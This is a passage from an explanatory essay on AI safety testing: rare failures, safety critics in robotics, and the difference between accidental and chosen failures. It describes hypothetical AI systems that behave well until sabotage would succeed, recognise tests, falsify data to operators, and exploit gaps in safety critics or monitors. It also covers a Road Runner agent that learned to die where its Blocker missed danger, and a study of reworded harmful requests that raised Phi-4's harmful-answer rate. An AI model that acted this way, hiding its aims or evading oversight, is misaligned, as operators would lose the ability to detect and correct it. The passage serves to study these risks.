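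If every copy of a controller in use has the same weakness, one unusual day may cause them all to fail at once, and Hubinger's estimate for several failures no longer applies. Engineers have the same problem with backup software. They sometimes have separate teams write versions of a program and let the versions vote, hoping that the versions won't all make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot show that the versions fail independently when failures are this rare.

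A failure rate measured in testing may not hold after deployment if the distribution of situations shifts. Suppose a controller handles ordinary conditions perfectly but causes a blackout in half of all voltage emergencies. If an emergency occurs once in ten million decisions, the failure rate is 1 in 20 million, and the controller has about an 86% chance of making three million test decisions without a blackout. The testers would then correctly conclude that it fails less than once in a million decisions. If new solar farms later make emergencies a thousand times more common, the failure rate rises to 1 in 20,000, even though the controller has not changed.

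Rewording a request can make a language model much more likely to answer it harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. They estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each version with the help of a deliberately unsafe copy of the model, because direct sampling would have taken too many samples. For a request about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous rewording. Most of the 25 rewordings would have had a smaller effect, and 10,000 samples are too few to check an estimate as low as 1 in a million. Still, a developer who tested only the original wording could have run hundreds of thousands of trials without seeing a failure that users of the most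 dangerous rewording would see about one time in five.

A *conditional failure* occurs only when the input has some feature that was absent from training. Hubinger's example is a system that behaves well unless its input shows that the year is 2030. If all the training inputs date from earlier years, its failure rate in training is zero. Ten billion clean trials would put an upper limit of 3 in 10 billion on its failure rate, but that limit would hold only for inputs from those years.

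If testers suspected that a failure depended on the date, they could change the date to check. But they would first have to think of the date, among countless other features that training might lack, and some triggers are impossible to construct in advance. A system trying to hide its behaviour could also look for differences between training and deployment. Running more tests of the same kind makes random failures easier to find, but it will never reveal a failure that depends on a condition those tests lack.

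## How do safety critics learn from few failures?

When a robot walks off a ledge, the record of its fall includes the steps that led there. Robotics researchers use such records to train a *safety critic*, a function that predicts how likely an action in a given state is to lead to failure. A robot with a good critic can turn back several steps before the ledge, so it may need fewer falls to learn than it would by ordinary trial and error. Training the critic still takes some failures, and the main methods differ in where they get them.

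### The equation behind the critic

A safety critic learns from a failure signal, c, which is 1 if the current state is a failure and 0 otherwise. For a walking robot, c might be 1 whenever the robot is lying on the ground. Researchers have to recognise a failure when it happens, but they do not have to list in advance all the situations that lead to one.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define the risk Q of taking action a in state s as:

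Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and E is the average over everything that might happen next. If s is already a failure, the risk is 1. Otherwise it is the average risk of the next action, multiplied by γ. This is a *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of one step in terms of the value of the next.

γ discounts later events, as in the reward formula for power grids. If γ is 1 and the episode ends at the first failure, Q is the probability that the system will ever fail.

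The critic is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it until the two sides of the equation roughly agree on the recorded steps. Before each action, the system compares Q with a threshold, ε. If Q is higher, the system either picks another action or hands control to a *recovery policy*, a second policy trained to reduce the risk.

### A corridor with a cliff

Suppose a robot walks along a corridor of five squares. Square 1 is the exit, where the walk ends safely, and square 5 is a cliff. On squares 2, 3 and 4 the robot steps left or right with equal probability.

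Let γ be 1, and let V(n) be the risk of standing on square n. V(1) is 0 and V(5) is 1. Each square in between has the average risk of its two neighbours:

V(2) = ½V(3)
V(3) = ½V(2) + ½V(4)
V(4) = ½V(3) + ½

Substituting the first and third lines into the second gives V(3) = ½V(3) + ¼, so V(3) = ½, V(2) = ¼ and V(4) = ¾. The risk of a move is the risk of the square it leads to. The table also gives the values for γ = 0.9, and for a robot that cannot step right from squares 3 and 4 because of a risk threshold of 0.6.

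| Move | Random steps, γ = 1 | Random steps, γ = 0.9 | Risky moves blocked, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left from 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right from 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Left from 3 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Right from 3 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Left from 4 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Right from 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The last column shows that risk depends on what the robot does later. Stepping from square 3 to square 4 is dangerous for a robot that moves at random, but harmless for one that always turns back at square 4. A critic trained on the random robot therefore overestimates the risk for the careful one.

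The discount also affects which actions pass the safety check. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) used a default discount of 0.7 and a default threshold of 0.1. With those defaults, an action that makes a failure certain seven steps later has a discounted risk of 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, so it passes.

In practice, a critic learns from recorded steps instead of solving the equations. Suppose it starts with a risk of 0 for every move, and the records include every move many times. The first pass through the data raises the risk of stepping off the cliff to 1. The second sets the risk of moving from square 3 to square 4 at 0.5, because half of the moves from square 4 are falls. The third raises the risk of both moves into square 3 to 0.25. Further passes bring the values towards those in the table.

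If the robot has never fallen, c is 0 in every recorded state. A risk of zero for every move then satisfies the equation, so a critic that starts at zero stays there and gives stepping off the cliff the same risk as walking to the exit. A neural network might start with a nonzero risk for the untried step, but nothing in the data would correct that estimate.

Failures also become scarce as the robot improves. If it starts on square 3 and steps right half the time, 100 falls take about 200 walks. If it steps right only 10% of the time, 100 falls take about 8,200 walks, and at 1% they take about 980,000.

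### Agents that forget their disasters

A learner can also forget what it learned from its failures. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* with a simple game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right and moves a little left or right each turn, with some random noise. It earns more reward the higher it stands, but if it goes too far, it falls off and the episode ends. A good player climbs most of the way and steps back whenever it gets too close to the edge.

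Lipton and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, or DQN, which estimates the total future reward of each action. It quickly learned to avoid the edge, but as training continued it went back to moving right wherever it stood, and fell again. In Cart-Pole, a standard test in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

A DQN usually trains on a *replay buffer*, a store of experience in which new steps push out old ones. Once the agent stops falling, its falls eventually drop out of the buffer. The remaining experience comes mostly from the slope, where moving right brings more reward, and nothing in the buffer stops the network from extending that pattern to the edge. A large penalty for falling has no effect once the buffer contains no falls. If developers keep all past experience, the falls still become a tiny share of it. Lipton and colleagues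 tried training on the falls more often than on other experience, but the resulting agent did no better than the ordinary DQN.

Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that predicts whether a state is within a few steps of a catastrophe. This network is simpler than the critic above because it classifies states as dangerous or safe without a Bellman equation. After each catastrophe, the last few states before it go into a permanent store of dangerous states, and the earlier ones go into a store of safe states. The fear network trains on equal numbers from both. When the DQN learns the value of an action, it uses the fear network's prediction, multiplied by a constant λ, as a penalty.

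In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, some agents kept failing when the fear network learned to recognise only the last five moves before a failure, because by then it was too late to keep the pole from falling. Lipton and colleagues had to extend the training window to 20 moves.

Lipton and colleagues also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. It raised the score in all three and reduced catastrophes in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agent died about as often as it did without it. They suggest that the agent may have learned to play in a way that made losing lives worth the extra points. An agent can make that trade when dangerous actions are only penalized, but not when they are blocked.

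The unsafe examples all came from the agent's own catastrophes, so intrinsic fear can help prevent repeat disasters but not the first one. Work on the idea continues in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), which studies how fear could benefit reinforcement-learning agents and draws on how the brain uses memory to judge danger.

### Practising where failure is allowed

Srinivasan and colleagues get their unsafe examples from a practice environment in which the agent can fail without doing much harm. They suggest a simulator, a robot that moves slowly, or a setting with a person present. Records of past accidents could also provide unsafe examples. In their experiments, both the practice and the final task took place in simulation.

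During practice, the agent learns an easier version of the task and trains the critic on its own failures. To keep the critic from overestimating risk, Srinivasan and colleagues train it mainly on recent attempts in which it was already blocking dangerous actions. They also favour actions just below the risk threshold, which give the most information about where danger begins. The agent then learns the harder task while the critic rejects risky actions. If the critic rejects every action the agent considers, the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

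In the first test, an agent with unsteady movements had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer route around them. It fell into the lava in about 1% of its attempts at the final task. It took the longer route when the risk threshold was 0.05 and the direct one when it was 0.2. In the second test, a four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, while an agent with the same practice but no critic fell about three times as often. In the third, a robotic hand had to turn a cube without dropping it. The agent with the critic dropped the cube less often than agents using any other method, but the agent without one turned it more successfully.

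*Learning to be Safe* also proves that the agent's discounted risk stays below the threshold, but only under demanding assumptions. The critic must estimate risk exactly, practice must cover every state and action that the final task involves, and a safe action must always be available. The proof also assumes that any action that can lead straight to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold. The default threshold is 10%, so the proof doesn't cover actions with a smaller but nonzero chance of immediate failure, such as the grid controller's one-in-a-million chance of a blackout.

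### Overestimating the risk

An agent without a practice environment has to learn about danger during the task itself. For this situation, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces a critic designed to overestimate risk. The critic learns from the agent's failures during training, and developers can add older data if they have any. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that learns only from its own experience has to fail a few times.

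The overestimate comes from an extra training term that raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. Suppose the robot in the corridor has often stepped left from square 4 but never right. If its policy might now step right, the term raises the predicted risk of that step. This gives the agent some protection from untried actions before it has failed, but the term raises their predicted risk whether they are harmless or fatal.

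When the agent acts, it draws up to 100 candidate actions and uses the critic to choose one with low predicted risk. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how much each update can change the policy, since the predictions of a critic trained on the old policy may be inaccurate for a very different one.

They tested the method on five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps, pushing a block without knocking it over and walking on four legs. It reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better performance on the tasks. A stricter limit on failures made the agent learn more slowly.

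Even when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the permitted probability of failure to zero, there were quite a few failures early in training, before the critic became accurate. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes. According to their analysis, if developers tighten the limit over time, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the amount of experience, like the total loss in Christiano's regret bound. This is good enough for a robot that can get up after it falls, but it doesn't protect against a failure that must never happen even once.

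### Staging failures in advance

Thananjeyan and colleagues create failures on purpose before the agent starts learning its task. In their navigation tests, they started the agent in different places and used simple hand-written policies to drive it into the nearest obstacle. In another test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it. To collect unsafe examples, they guided the arm towards the red block and added random movements once it was close.

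This method, Recovery RL, uses the staged failures to train both a critic and a recovery policy. A separate task policy learns only to maximize reward, without regard to safety. Whenever the critic rates the task policy's proposed action as too risky, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy then trains on the result as if its own proposal had caused it. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task, because the task policy never learned what its rejected proposals led to.

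Thananjeyan and colleagues measured success by the ratio of completed tasks to safety violations, adding one to each number to avoid dividing by zero. A method with 99 successes and 9 violations therefore scores 10. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical research robot, which had to reach a target without touching plastic obstacles, it was 3 times as high, though each method had only three runs. The other methods often completed a similar number of tasks with many more violations, but a ratio 3 times as high does not necessarily mean a third as many violations.

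The simulated comparison included Srinivasan and colleagues' own method, which used a critic with the same staged data, so Recovery RL's advantage must have come mainly from how it used the critic. In the block-lifting tasks, this advantage depended on a recovery policy that could plan ahead with a learned model of the environment. A recovery policy without such a model did much worse.

For lifting the block, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance, although the standard data set had 20,000. With fewer than 1,000, performance dropped sharply. Most of the steps in the standard data set may not have been failures. Leaving out the advance training altogether did much more harm than leaving out later updates to the critic and recovery policy.

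When violations occurred, the recovery policy was usually already in control. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the system could call a human supervisor at that point. Staging failures works only when people can tolerate the harm, which rules out a national blackout.

### Letting a person block the action

A person can produce an unsafe example without the harm by stopping the agent just before a catastrophe. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this in three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game, blocked catastrophic actions and replaced them with safe ones. The agent received a penalty for each blocked attempt. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it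 supervised the agent for the rest of training.

Saunders and colleagues chose the catastrophes themselves. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level, which usually means avoiding the Coyote that chases it. A person could prevent all of these at the last moment without being good at the game. The researchers did not test catastrophes that become unavoidable hundreds of frames before they happen, and expected their method to be less useful in those cases.

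Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker supervised them, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one that had been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder. The unsupervised agent died about once every 200 frames, partly because dying at the right moment let it repeat the first level, where it could earn more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented this at first. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way to do it, by waiting in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had presumably not learned to recognise danger in that unusual position, and the death rate rose almost to its unsupervised level. The agent had found a gap in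 the Blocker's training through random exploration, and the reward then reinforced exploiting it, so the later deaths were learned behaviour rather than accidents.

Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames, then retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell to about one every 10,000 frames, a fiftieth of the unsupervised rate.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether penalties alone would prevent catastrophes once the person stopped blocking. In all three games, the agents kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, forgetting seems to have been the cause. An agent that always chose its most probable action attempted a catastrophe about once in 13 episodes while it kept learning, but never did so after they stopped its learning. The Blocker therefore has to stay on as long as the agent learns.

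The method's main cost is the person's time, which Saunders and colleagues calculate as:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and the Blocker trained on 120 catastrophes, so the person had to watch for a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, so a person would have to watch for at least a year.

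To reduce the human labour this takes, Saunders and colleagues suggested agents that seek out catastrophes early, while someone is there to block them, and systems that call the person only near danger or in unfamiliar situations. The second approach would have to recognise every new kind of catastrophe in time, or the person would not be watching when it happened.

More recent research on robots tries to automate more of the supervisor's work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that existing systems generally rely on a human operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. It uses an intervention agent, which learns alongside the robot's policy, to decide when to step in, supply the correction and decide when to return control. A person can still take over if the agent fails.

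## What changes when the agent chooses the failure?

A robot that walks off a cliff because it did not recognise the edge has run into an *environmental hazard*, a danger in its surroundings that it meets through ignorance or clumsiness. Suppose instead that an AI system runs a power grid well for years, because its operators would otherwise replace it, and sabotages the grid on the first day that nobody could stop it. This is a *chosen failure*, a harmful act that a competent system selects because the act serves its learned goal.

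An agent can choose a failure in this sense without being conscious or malicious. The Road Runner agent that Saunders and colleagues trained came close to doing so when it learned to die in a corner that the Blocker did not classify as dangerous.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, draws a similar line between mistakes and misalignment. Its example of a mistake is an AI agent that overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. If the agent knew this and overloaded the line anyway, against its developer's intent, that would be misalignment. The paper uses "know" very broadly, so a system can count as misaligned if it has picked up an instinctive bias or if training has taught it to believe that a harmful action is good.

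### Benign and malign failures

In 2018 Paul Christiano distinguished *benign* from *malign* failures. In a benign failure, a system performs badly because it does not know how to handle a new situation. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit its confusion. Christiano accepted that benign failures, like human incompetence, might threaten humanity if the stakes were high enough, but they do not systematically push the world away from what people value. In a malign failure, the system remains competent and applies its intelligence to a goal that nobody intended.

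Christiano thought malign failures were less likely than benign ones, and that developers might be able to rule out malign failures even in the worst case. He did not think it necessary, or even possible, to do the same for benign failures.

He also gave an example where the distinction is unclear. In it, a system predicts what a person wants, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A slightly wrong prediction is incompetence, but the search favours strategies with high predicted scores, including any that score well only because the prediction is wrong. If a grid controller wrongly predicts that its operators want few alarms, when they want few faults, the strategy it rates highest may be to disable the sensors. Its error would then lead it to use all its intelligence against the people it was supposed to help.

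Christiano hoped to sharpen the line by building *corrigible* systems, which let people correct them and help people do so, instead of systems that work out on their own which outcome is best and pursue it. He called this hope highly speculative.

### Six assumptions about failure

Safety critics and related methods work best under certain assumptions about how failures happen. The table shows whether six of these assumptions hold for a robot that does not recognise a cliff and for a competent system that behaves well until a harmful act would succeed.

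| Assumption | Robot at an unrecognised cliff | System that waits until harm would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard stays where it is | True: training the robot does not move the edge | False: the danger depends on the system's abilities and on what its operators would notice |
| Failure can be observed | Usually true: a fall is easy to detect | Doubtful: the act may look harmless, or the system may falsify the evidence |
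| Near misses are informative | True: slips near the edge resemble falls | Mostly false: the system avoids attempts that would fail |
| Exploration reveals danger | True, at the cost of some falls | Mostly false: random actions rarely add up to a skilled act |
| The critic's errors are not sought out | Mostly true, unless the reward favours them | False: an error may be the system's best opportunity |
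| More skill means fewer failures | Usually true | False if the system's goal is harmful |

An agent can learn to avoid a moving hazard. The Coyote in Road Runner chases the player, but it follows the same rules however much the agent learns, so past deaths remain a guide to future ones. Failures that the agent chooses are different because the agent can respond to precautions. A fence along a cliff keeps preventing falls, but if operators block one route to sabotage, a system with the same goal can look for another.

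Training can affect when such a system acts. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a model that learns from its inputs what its training rewards, and starts to appear aligned before training has changed its real goal. Training then has little to correct, because the model already behaves well.

The second assumption, that people can observe a failure, is reasonable for a robot that falls over. But Christiano (2019) warns in *Learning with catastrophes* that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge. He thinks the judge should be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training and has a good way to find out what that system is doing. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* gives the example of an AI that hacks into the data centre it runs in and feeds its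 operators fake data, so everything seems fine. A critic trained on that data would rate the hacking as safe.

Near misses help an agent avoid cliffs because the moments before one fall resemble the moments before another. Lipton and colleagues' fear network relied on this resemblance to learn to recognise the top of the slope. A misaligned system that acts only when it expects to succeed makes no tentative attempts beforehand, so its record until then may look just like an aligned system's. It could overestimate its chances and get caught, which would give developers a valuable example, but this will happen less often the better its judgement is.

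Exploration also works much better for simple hazards. In the five-square corridor with a cliff at one end, a robot that starts in the middle and moves at random has a one in four chance of falling within two steps. Suppose that sabotaging a power grid takes 20 correct steps in a row, with ten options at each step. A system acting at random would succeed about once in 100 billion billion attempts, while one that understood the grid might succeed on its first. Developers could test a system by giving it a realistic opportunity for sabotage, but a system that recognises the test can behave well until it is over.

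### When the agent looks for the critic's errors

Suppose a controller considers 10,000 possible actions, 100 of them dangerous. Its critic approves all the safe actions and rejects all but one of the dangerous ones. If the controller picks at random from the 9,901 approved actions, it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the dangerous one. But if the dangerous action serves its goal best, a controller that always takes the best approved action will pick it every time, even though the critic is just as accurate.

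*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, discusses this problem for any "helper" model that trains or checks a main AI system. The risk depends on whether the main system is able to exploit the helper's errors and whether it has an incentive to do so. The article's ratings, which it calls subjective, include these:

| What the helper does | Main system's ability to exploit it | Main system's incentive |
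|---|---|---|
| Scores the main system's behaviour in training | Medium | High |
| Provides behaviour for the main system to imitate | Medium | Low |
| Tests or inspects the main system | Low | Medium |

When a helper supplies the training score, the main system can get a higher score by fooling the helper. Ordinary training can therefore lead the system to exploit the helper's errors, even if the system has no concept of deception. Human feedback during training can correct this, but the system may exploit new errors faster than people can respond, or learn to fool them too.

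If a helper only inspects the main system, the main system is not trained to score well on the inspection. There is still some pressure to pass if developers use the results to decide whether to abandon a training run or change its settings, because they will tend to keep the versions that pass. A system that understands its situation and has long-term goals might also try to pass a final inspection, though this would be difficult because it might not know which tests to expect and could not practise on them.

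Making the critic more capable may not be enough. In an experiment that the FAR.AI article describes, researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Go programs should be unusually hard to exploit because they are designed to resist opponents. The result shows that a system can perform very well on average and still make errors that a determined opponent finds, though it does not prove that every critic has such weaknesses.

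### Does more skill mean fewer failures?

A more skilled robot recognises more edges and recovers from more stumbles, so Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among four main remedies for AI mistakes. The others are avoiding AI where the stakes are extreme, checking that its actions are safe before they take effect, and deploying it in stages. Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones when there is no adversary. They therefore consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misalignment or misuse.

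If a system has a harmful goal, greater skill helps it hide what it is doing and choose a better moment to act. Improving its capabilities could then reduce accidents while making a deliberate catastrophe more likely.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer evidence that accidents may remain common even as models improve. They divide a model's error into *bias*, which is consistent across attempts at the same task, and *variance*, which differs from one attempt to the next:

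error = bias² + variance

Suppose one controller always sets the voltage 1 unit too high, so its bias is 1 and its variance is 0. A second sets it 1 unit too high half the time and 1 unit too low the other half. Its average setting is correct, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 1. Both have an error of 1, but only the first behaves as if it were pursuing the wrong target.

Averaging the settings from many runs would largely fix the second controller but would not help the first. Hägele and colleagues confirmed on science questions that combining a model's answers reduces variance without affecting bias. They point out that this is impractical for most actions in the world, because people usually cannot restore the original situation and let the system try again. Even purely random errors can therefore cause an irreversible catastrophe.

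Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, usually sampling at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. In one family of models, the larger versions were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share due to variance stayed the same or rose with size, although the trend was noisy. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

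These results are weaker evidence about failures that an agent chooses but delays until it has an opportunity. The tests would show no error of either kind in a system that behaves well until a harmful act would succeed. The tasks used to measure bias also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training objectives suited those tasks well. They worry that bias would become the main kind of error if developers trained increasingly capable models on a badly specified objective.

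Their conclusion is also compatible with Google DeepMind's view. Accidents could be far more common than chosen failures but less severe, because an accident does the most damage only by chance, while a competent system with a harmful goal can look for the most damaging option.

### Judging decisions as well as outcomes

*Learning with catastrophes* assumes that some policies avoid catastrophe whatever their environment does. In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah, who later became the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, pointed out that this is a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything a computer could calculate, and the judge considers only outcomes, no policy can be safe, because for any outcome the judge would call catastrophic, some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does.

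Suppose a judge counts every blackout as a catastrophe. In one possible environment, an earthquake destroys every transmission line on the tenth day. Every controller fails there, however well it behaves, so training cannot find one that passes. To avoid this, developers have to restrict the environments they consider or have the judge assess the agent's decisions as well as the outcome.

Another commenter, rmoehn, replied that Christiano had already dealt with this, because his judge sees the agent's actions and blames it only for a terrible decision in plausible circumstances. Shah answered that he was asking what the judge would have to do in practice. A judge that excuses unforeseeable disasters helps prevent the catastrophes an agent could have foreseen, which is a weaker aim than preventing all catastrophes. Shah thought the essay should have said that the judge needs to be able to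 excuse unforeseeable disasters, and rmoehn agreed. rmoehn suggested that an agent held responsible for every possible disaster would spend so much effort predicting and preparing for them that it would neglect its main task.

Assessing decisions also makes it possible to catch harmful acts that fail. If a controller tries to cause a blackout and a safety device stops it, the decision was terrible even though the outcome was fine. But judging is harder when an agent may have intended the harm, because the judge needs to know why it acted. For a robot at a cliff, it may be enough to know whether the edge was visible. Two grid controllers, however, might open the same switch, one because it misread a sensor and the other because it wanted a blackout. The first needs practice at reading sensors, while penalizing the second might only teach it to wait for a better opportunity.

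### Harder to sample but perhaps easier to avoid

Chosen failures are arguably the harder problem because developers may never see one in training, so they would have no sabotage to penalize.

Redwood Research argues that chosen failures should be easier to avoid in another respect. Its researchers trained a model to detect injuries in fictional stories and found that it could fail because it didn't understand that a passage described an injury. Even a model trying its best would make this mistake. A larger model might make it less often, but that would be weak evidence about its alignment.

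The catastrophes that most worry Redwood Research, such as the hacking of the data centre, take great skill to cause. An AI needs no special ability to refrain from hacking, whereas a robot needs good perception and balance to stay away from an unfamiliar cliff. Given the right incentives, AI systems "just need to not do it". The researchers call this one of their core reasons for optimism about alignment.

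Redwood Research suggested studying the idea by changing its own experiment. A model would write stories instead of detecting injuries, and would fail only if it described an injury vividly. A very weak model would almost never fail, because it could not write well enough. A model that did fail would have to understand something about how such descriptions work, so it should be able to learn to avoid them. Redwood said it did not know whether this would work so well in practice.

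Christiano made a related point in a discussion with Shah about *verification*, proving that a system does not behave badly on any input. Shah expected verification to require far more checks than training the system. Christiano replied that it might not if the safety property was easy to satisfy and the task was hard. For example, a network with random parameters will not carry out a skilled act of sabotage, while running a national grid might take nearly all of a network's capacity. Shah agreed that his objection would not always apply.

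These arguments concern what a system can learn. They do not show that the incentives Redwood Research assumes are present. If training never includes a situation in which sabotage would benefit the system, the system can have every ability it needs to refrain from sabotage and still not be disposed to refrain.

Christiano's other reason for hope is that the source of a malign failure may be visible inside the model before the failure happens. Training makes a network intelligent only by improving its performance on training inputs, so a part that did nothing on those inputs could not have become intelligent. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it must use parts of the network that were active in training, even if those parts produced good behavior at the time. Researchers could therefore look for warning signs while the model works on ordinary training data, without having to understand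 everything it might do.

He illustrated this with a deliberately strange story in which aliens simulate human evolution to produce mathematicians. The aliens take some humans out of the simulation and test them, and the humans solve every problem. If the aliens could read the humans' minds, they might find that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

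Researchers would find much less by looking inside the network of the robot that falls. The network may have no representation of the cliff edge, so they would have to notice that something was missing. Christiano therefore thought that looking inside models was much more promising for malign failures than for benign ones.

Shah doubted the argument because it seemed to assume that AI systems would not generalize well beyond their training data. He had some sympathy for that assumption but was not confident in it, especially for systems with general intelligence. Christiano replied that he was not assuming this. He said a system could act intelligently in completely new situations, but the parts responsible for its intelligence must still have done something during training. Shah said that this made sense and that he had misread the original wording.

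Even if Christiano is right, those parts may look harmless. To do its job, a grid controller needs to predict how operators will respond to an alarm, and it could use the same ability to hide sabotage. Researchers who found the ability would still have to work out how the controller might use it. A system might also spend 99% of its thinking doing exactly what an aligned system would do and 1% considering whether the time had come to turn against its operators. Finding that 1% could require a nearly complete understanding of the network.

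Training a model against the failures researchers find could make the remaining ones harder to find. Christiano warned that repeated rounds might remove the failures people can understand and leave those they cannot. He thought developers who had any doubts about their methods and saw one potential catastrophe inside a model should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of training the problem away and carrying on.

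## Can an agent avoid irreversible mistakes by asking for help?

The "Heaven or Hell" puzzle showed that an agent that can learn only by trying actions cannot tell whether an untried action is harmless or would cause an irreversible catastrophe. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that researchers usually avoid this difficulty by assuming either that the environment contains no traps or that the agent starts afresh after each episode. Learning algorithms designed for fairly general environments on these assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter.

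An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in any environment a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. This is a modest standard because earlier mistakes don't count, so an agent stuck in a trap meets it if nothing better is possible there. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that such an agent is certain to eventually be either destroyed or so incapacitated that it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself.

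The proof shows that the agent must keep trying every sequence of actions, assuming it isn't already getting nearly the highest reward forever. Suppose it tries some sequence ten times and then gives it up. Its experience is consistent with a world in which the eleventh attempt would bring the highest possible reward forever. To be asymptotically optimal, it has to do well in that world too, so it must eventually try again, and the same argument applies after every further attempt. If the sequence has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 1 in 23,000.

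One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

People rarely learn about cliffs by trial and error, because they can ask someone. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues proposed a model in which the agent has a mentor. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input, such as the current readings from a power grid, and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do.

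The payoff in a round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs, and the agent's regret is the difference between two products:

regret = (μ₁ᵐ × μ₂ᵐ × … × μ_Tᵐ) − (μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T)

Here μ₁ is the payoff of the agent's action in round 1, and μ₁ᵐ is the payoff the mentor's action would have had on the same input.

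A small average risk per round can still make catastrophe likely over many rounds. At a risk of 0.1% per round, the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If the mentor would certainly have survived, the agent's regret is 0.63.

Most guarantees in learning theory, including Christiano's low-stakes bound, limit the sum of the losses instead. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe. Its average risk is 0.1% per round, but its chance of survival is about 1 in 38,000. If it makes 1,000 such mistakes in a million rounds, the average risk is ten times lower, but survival is practically impossible. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as T grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, so the number of queries must be *sublinear* in T, meaning that the share of rounds in which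 the agent asks for help approaches zero.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

### Why a mentor is not enough

Plaut and colleagues first prove that if an algorithm makes a sublinear number of queries, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. This means that in some environments, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe but the agent is almost certain to cause one.

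The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. Knowing which is safe in one section does not help the agent in the next, so it has to guess in every section where it has not asked for help.

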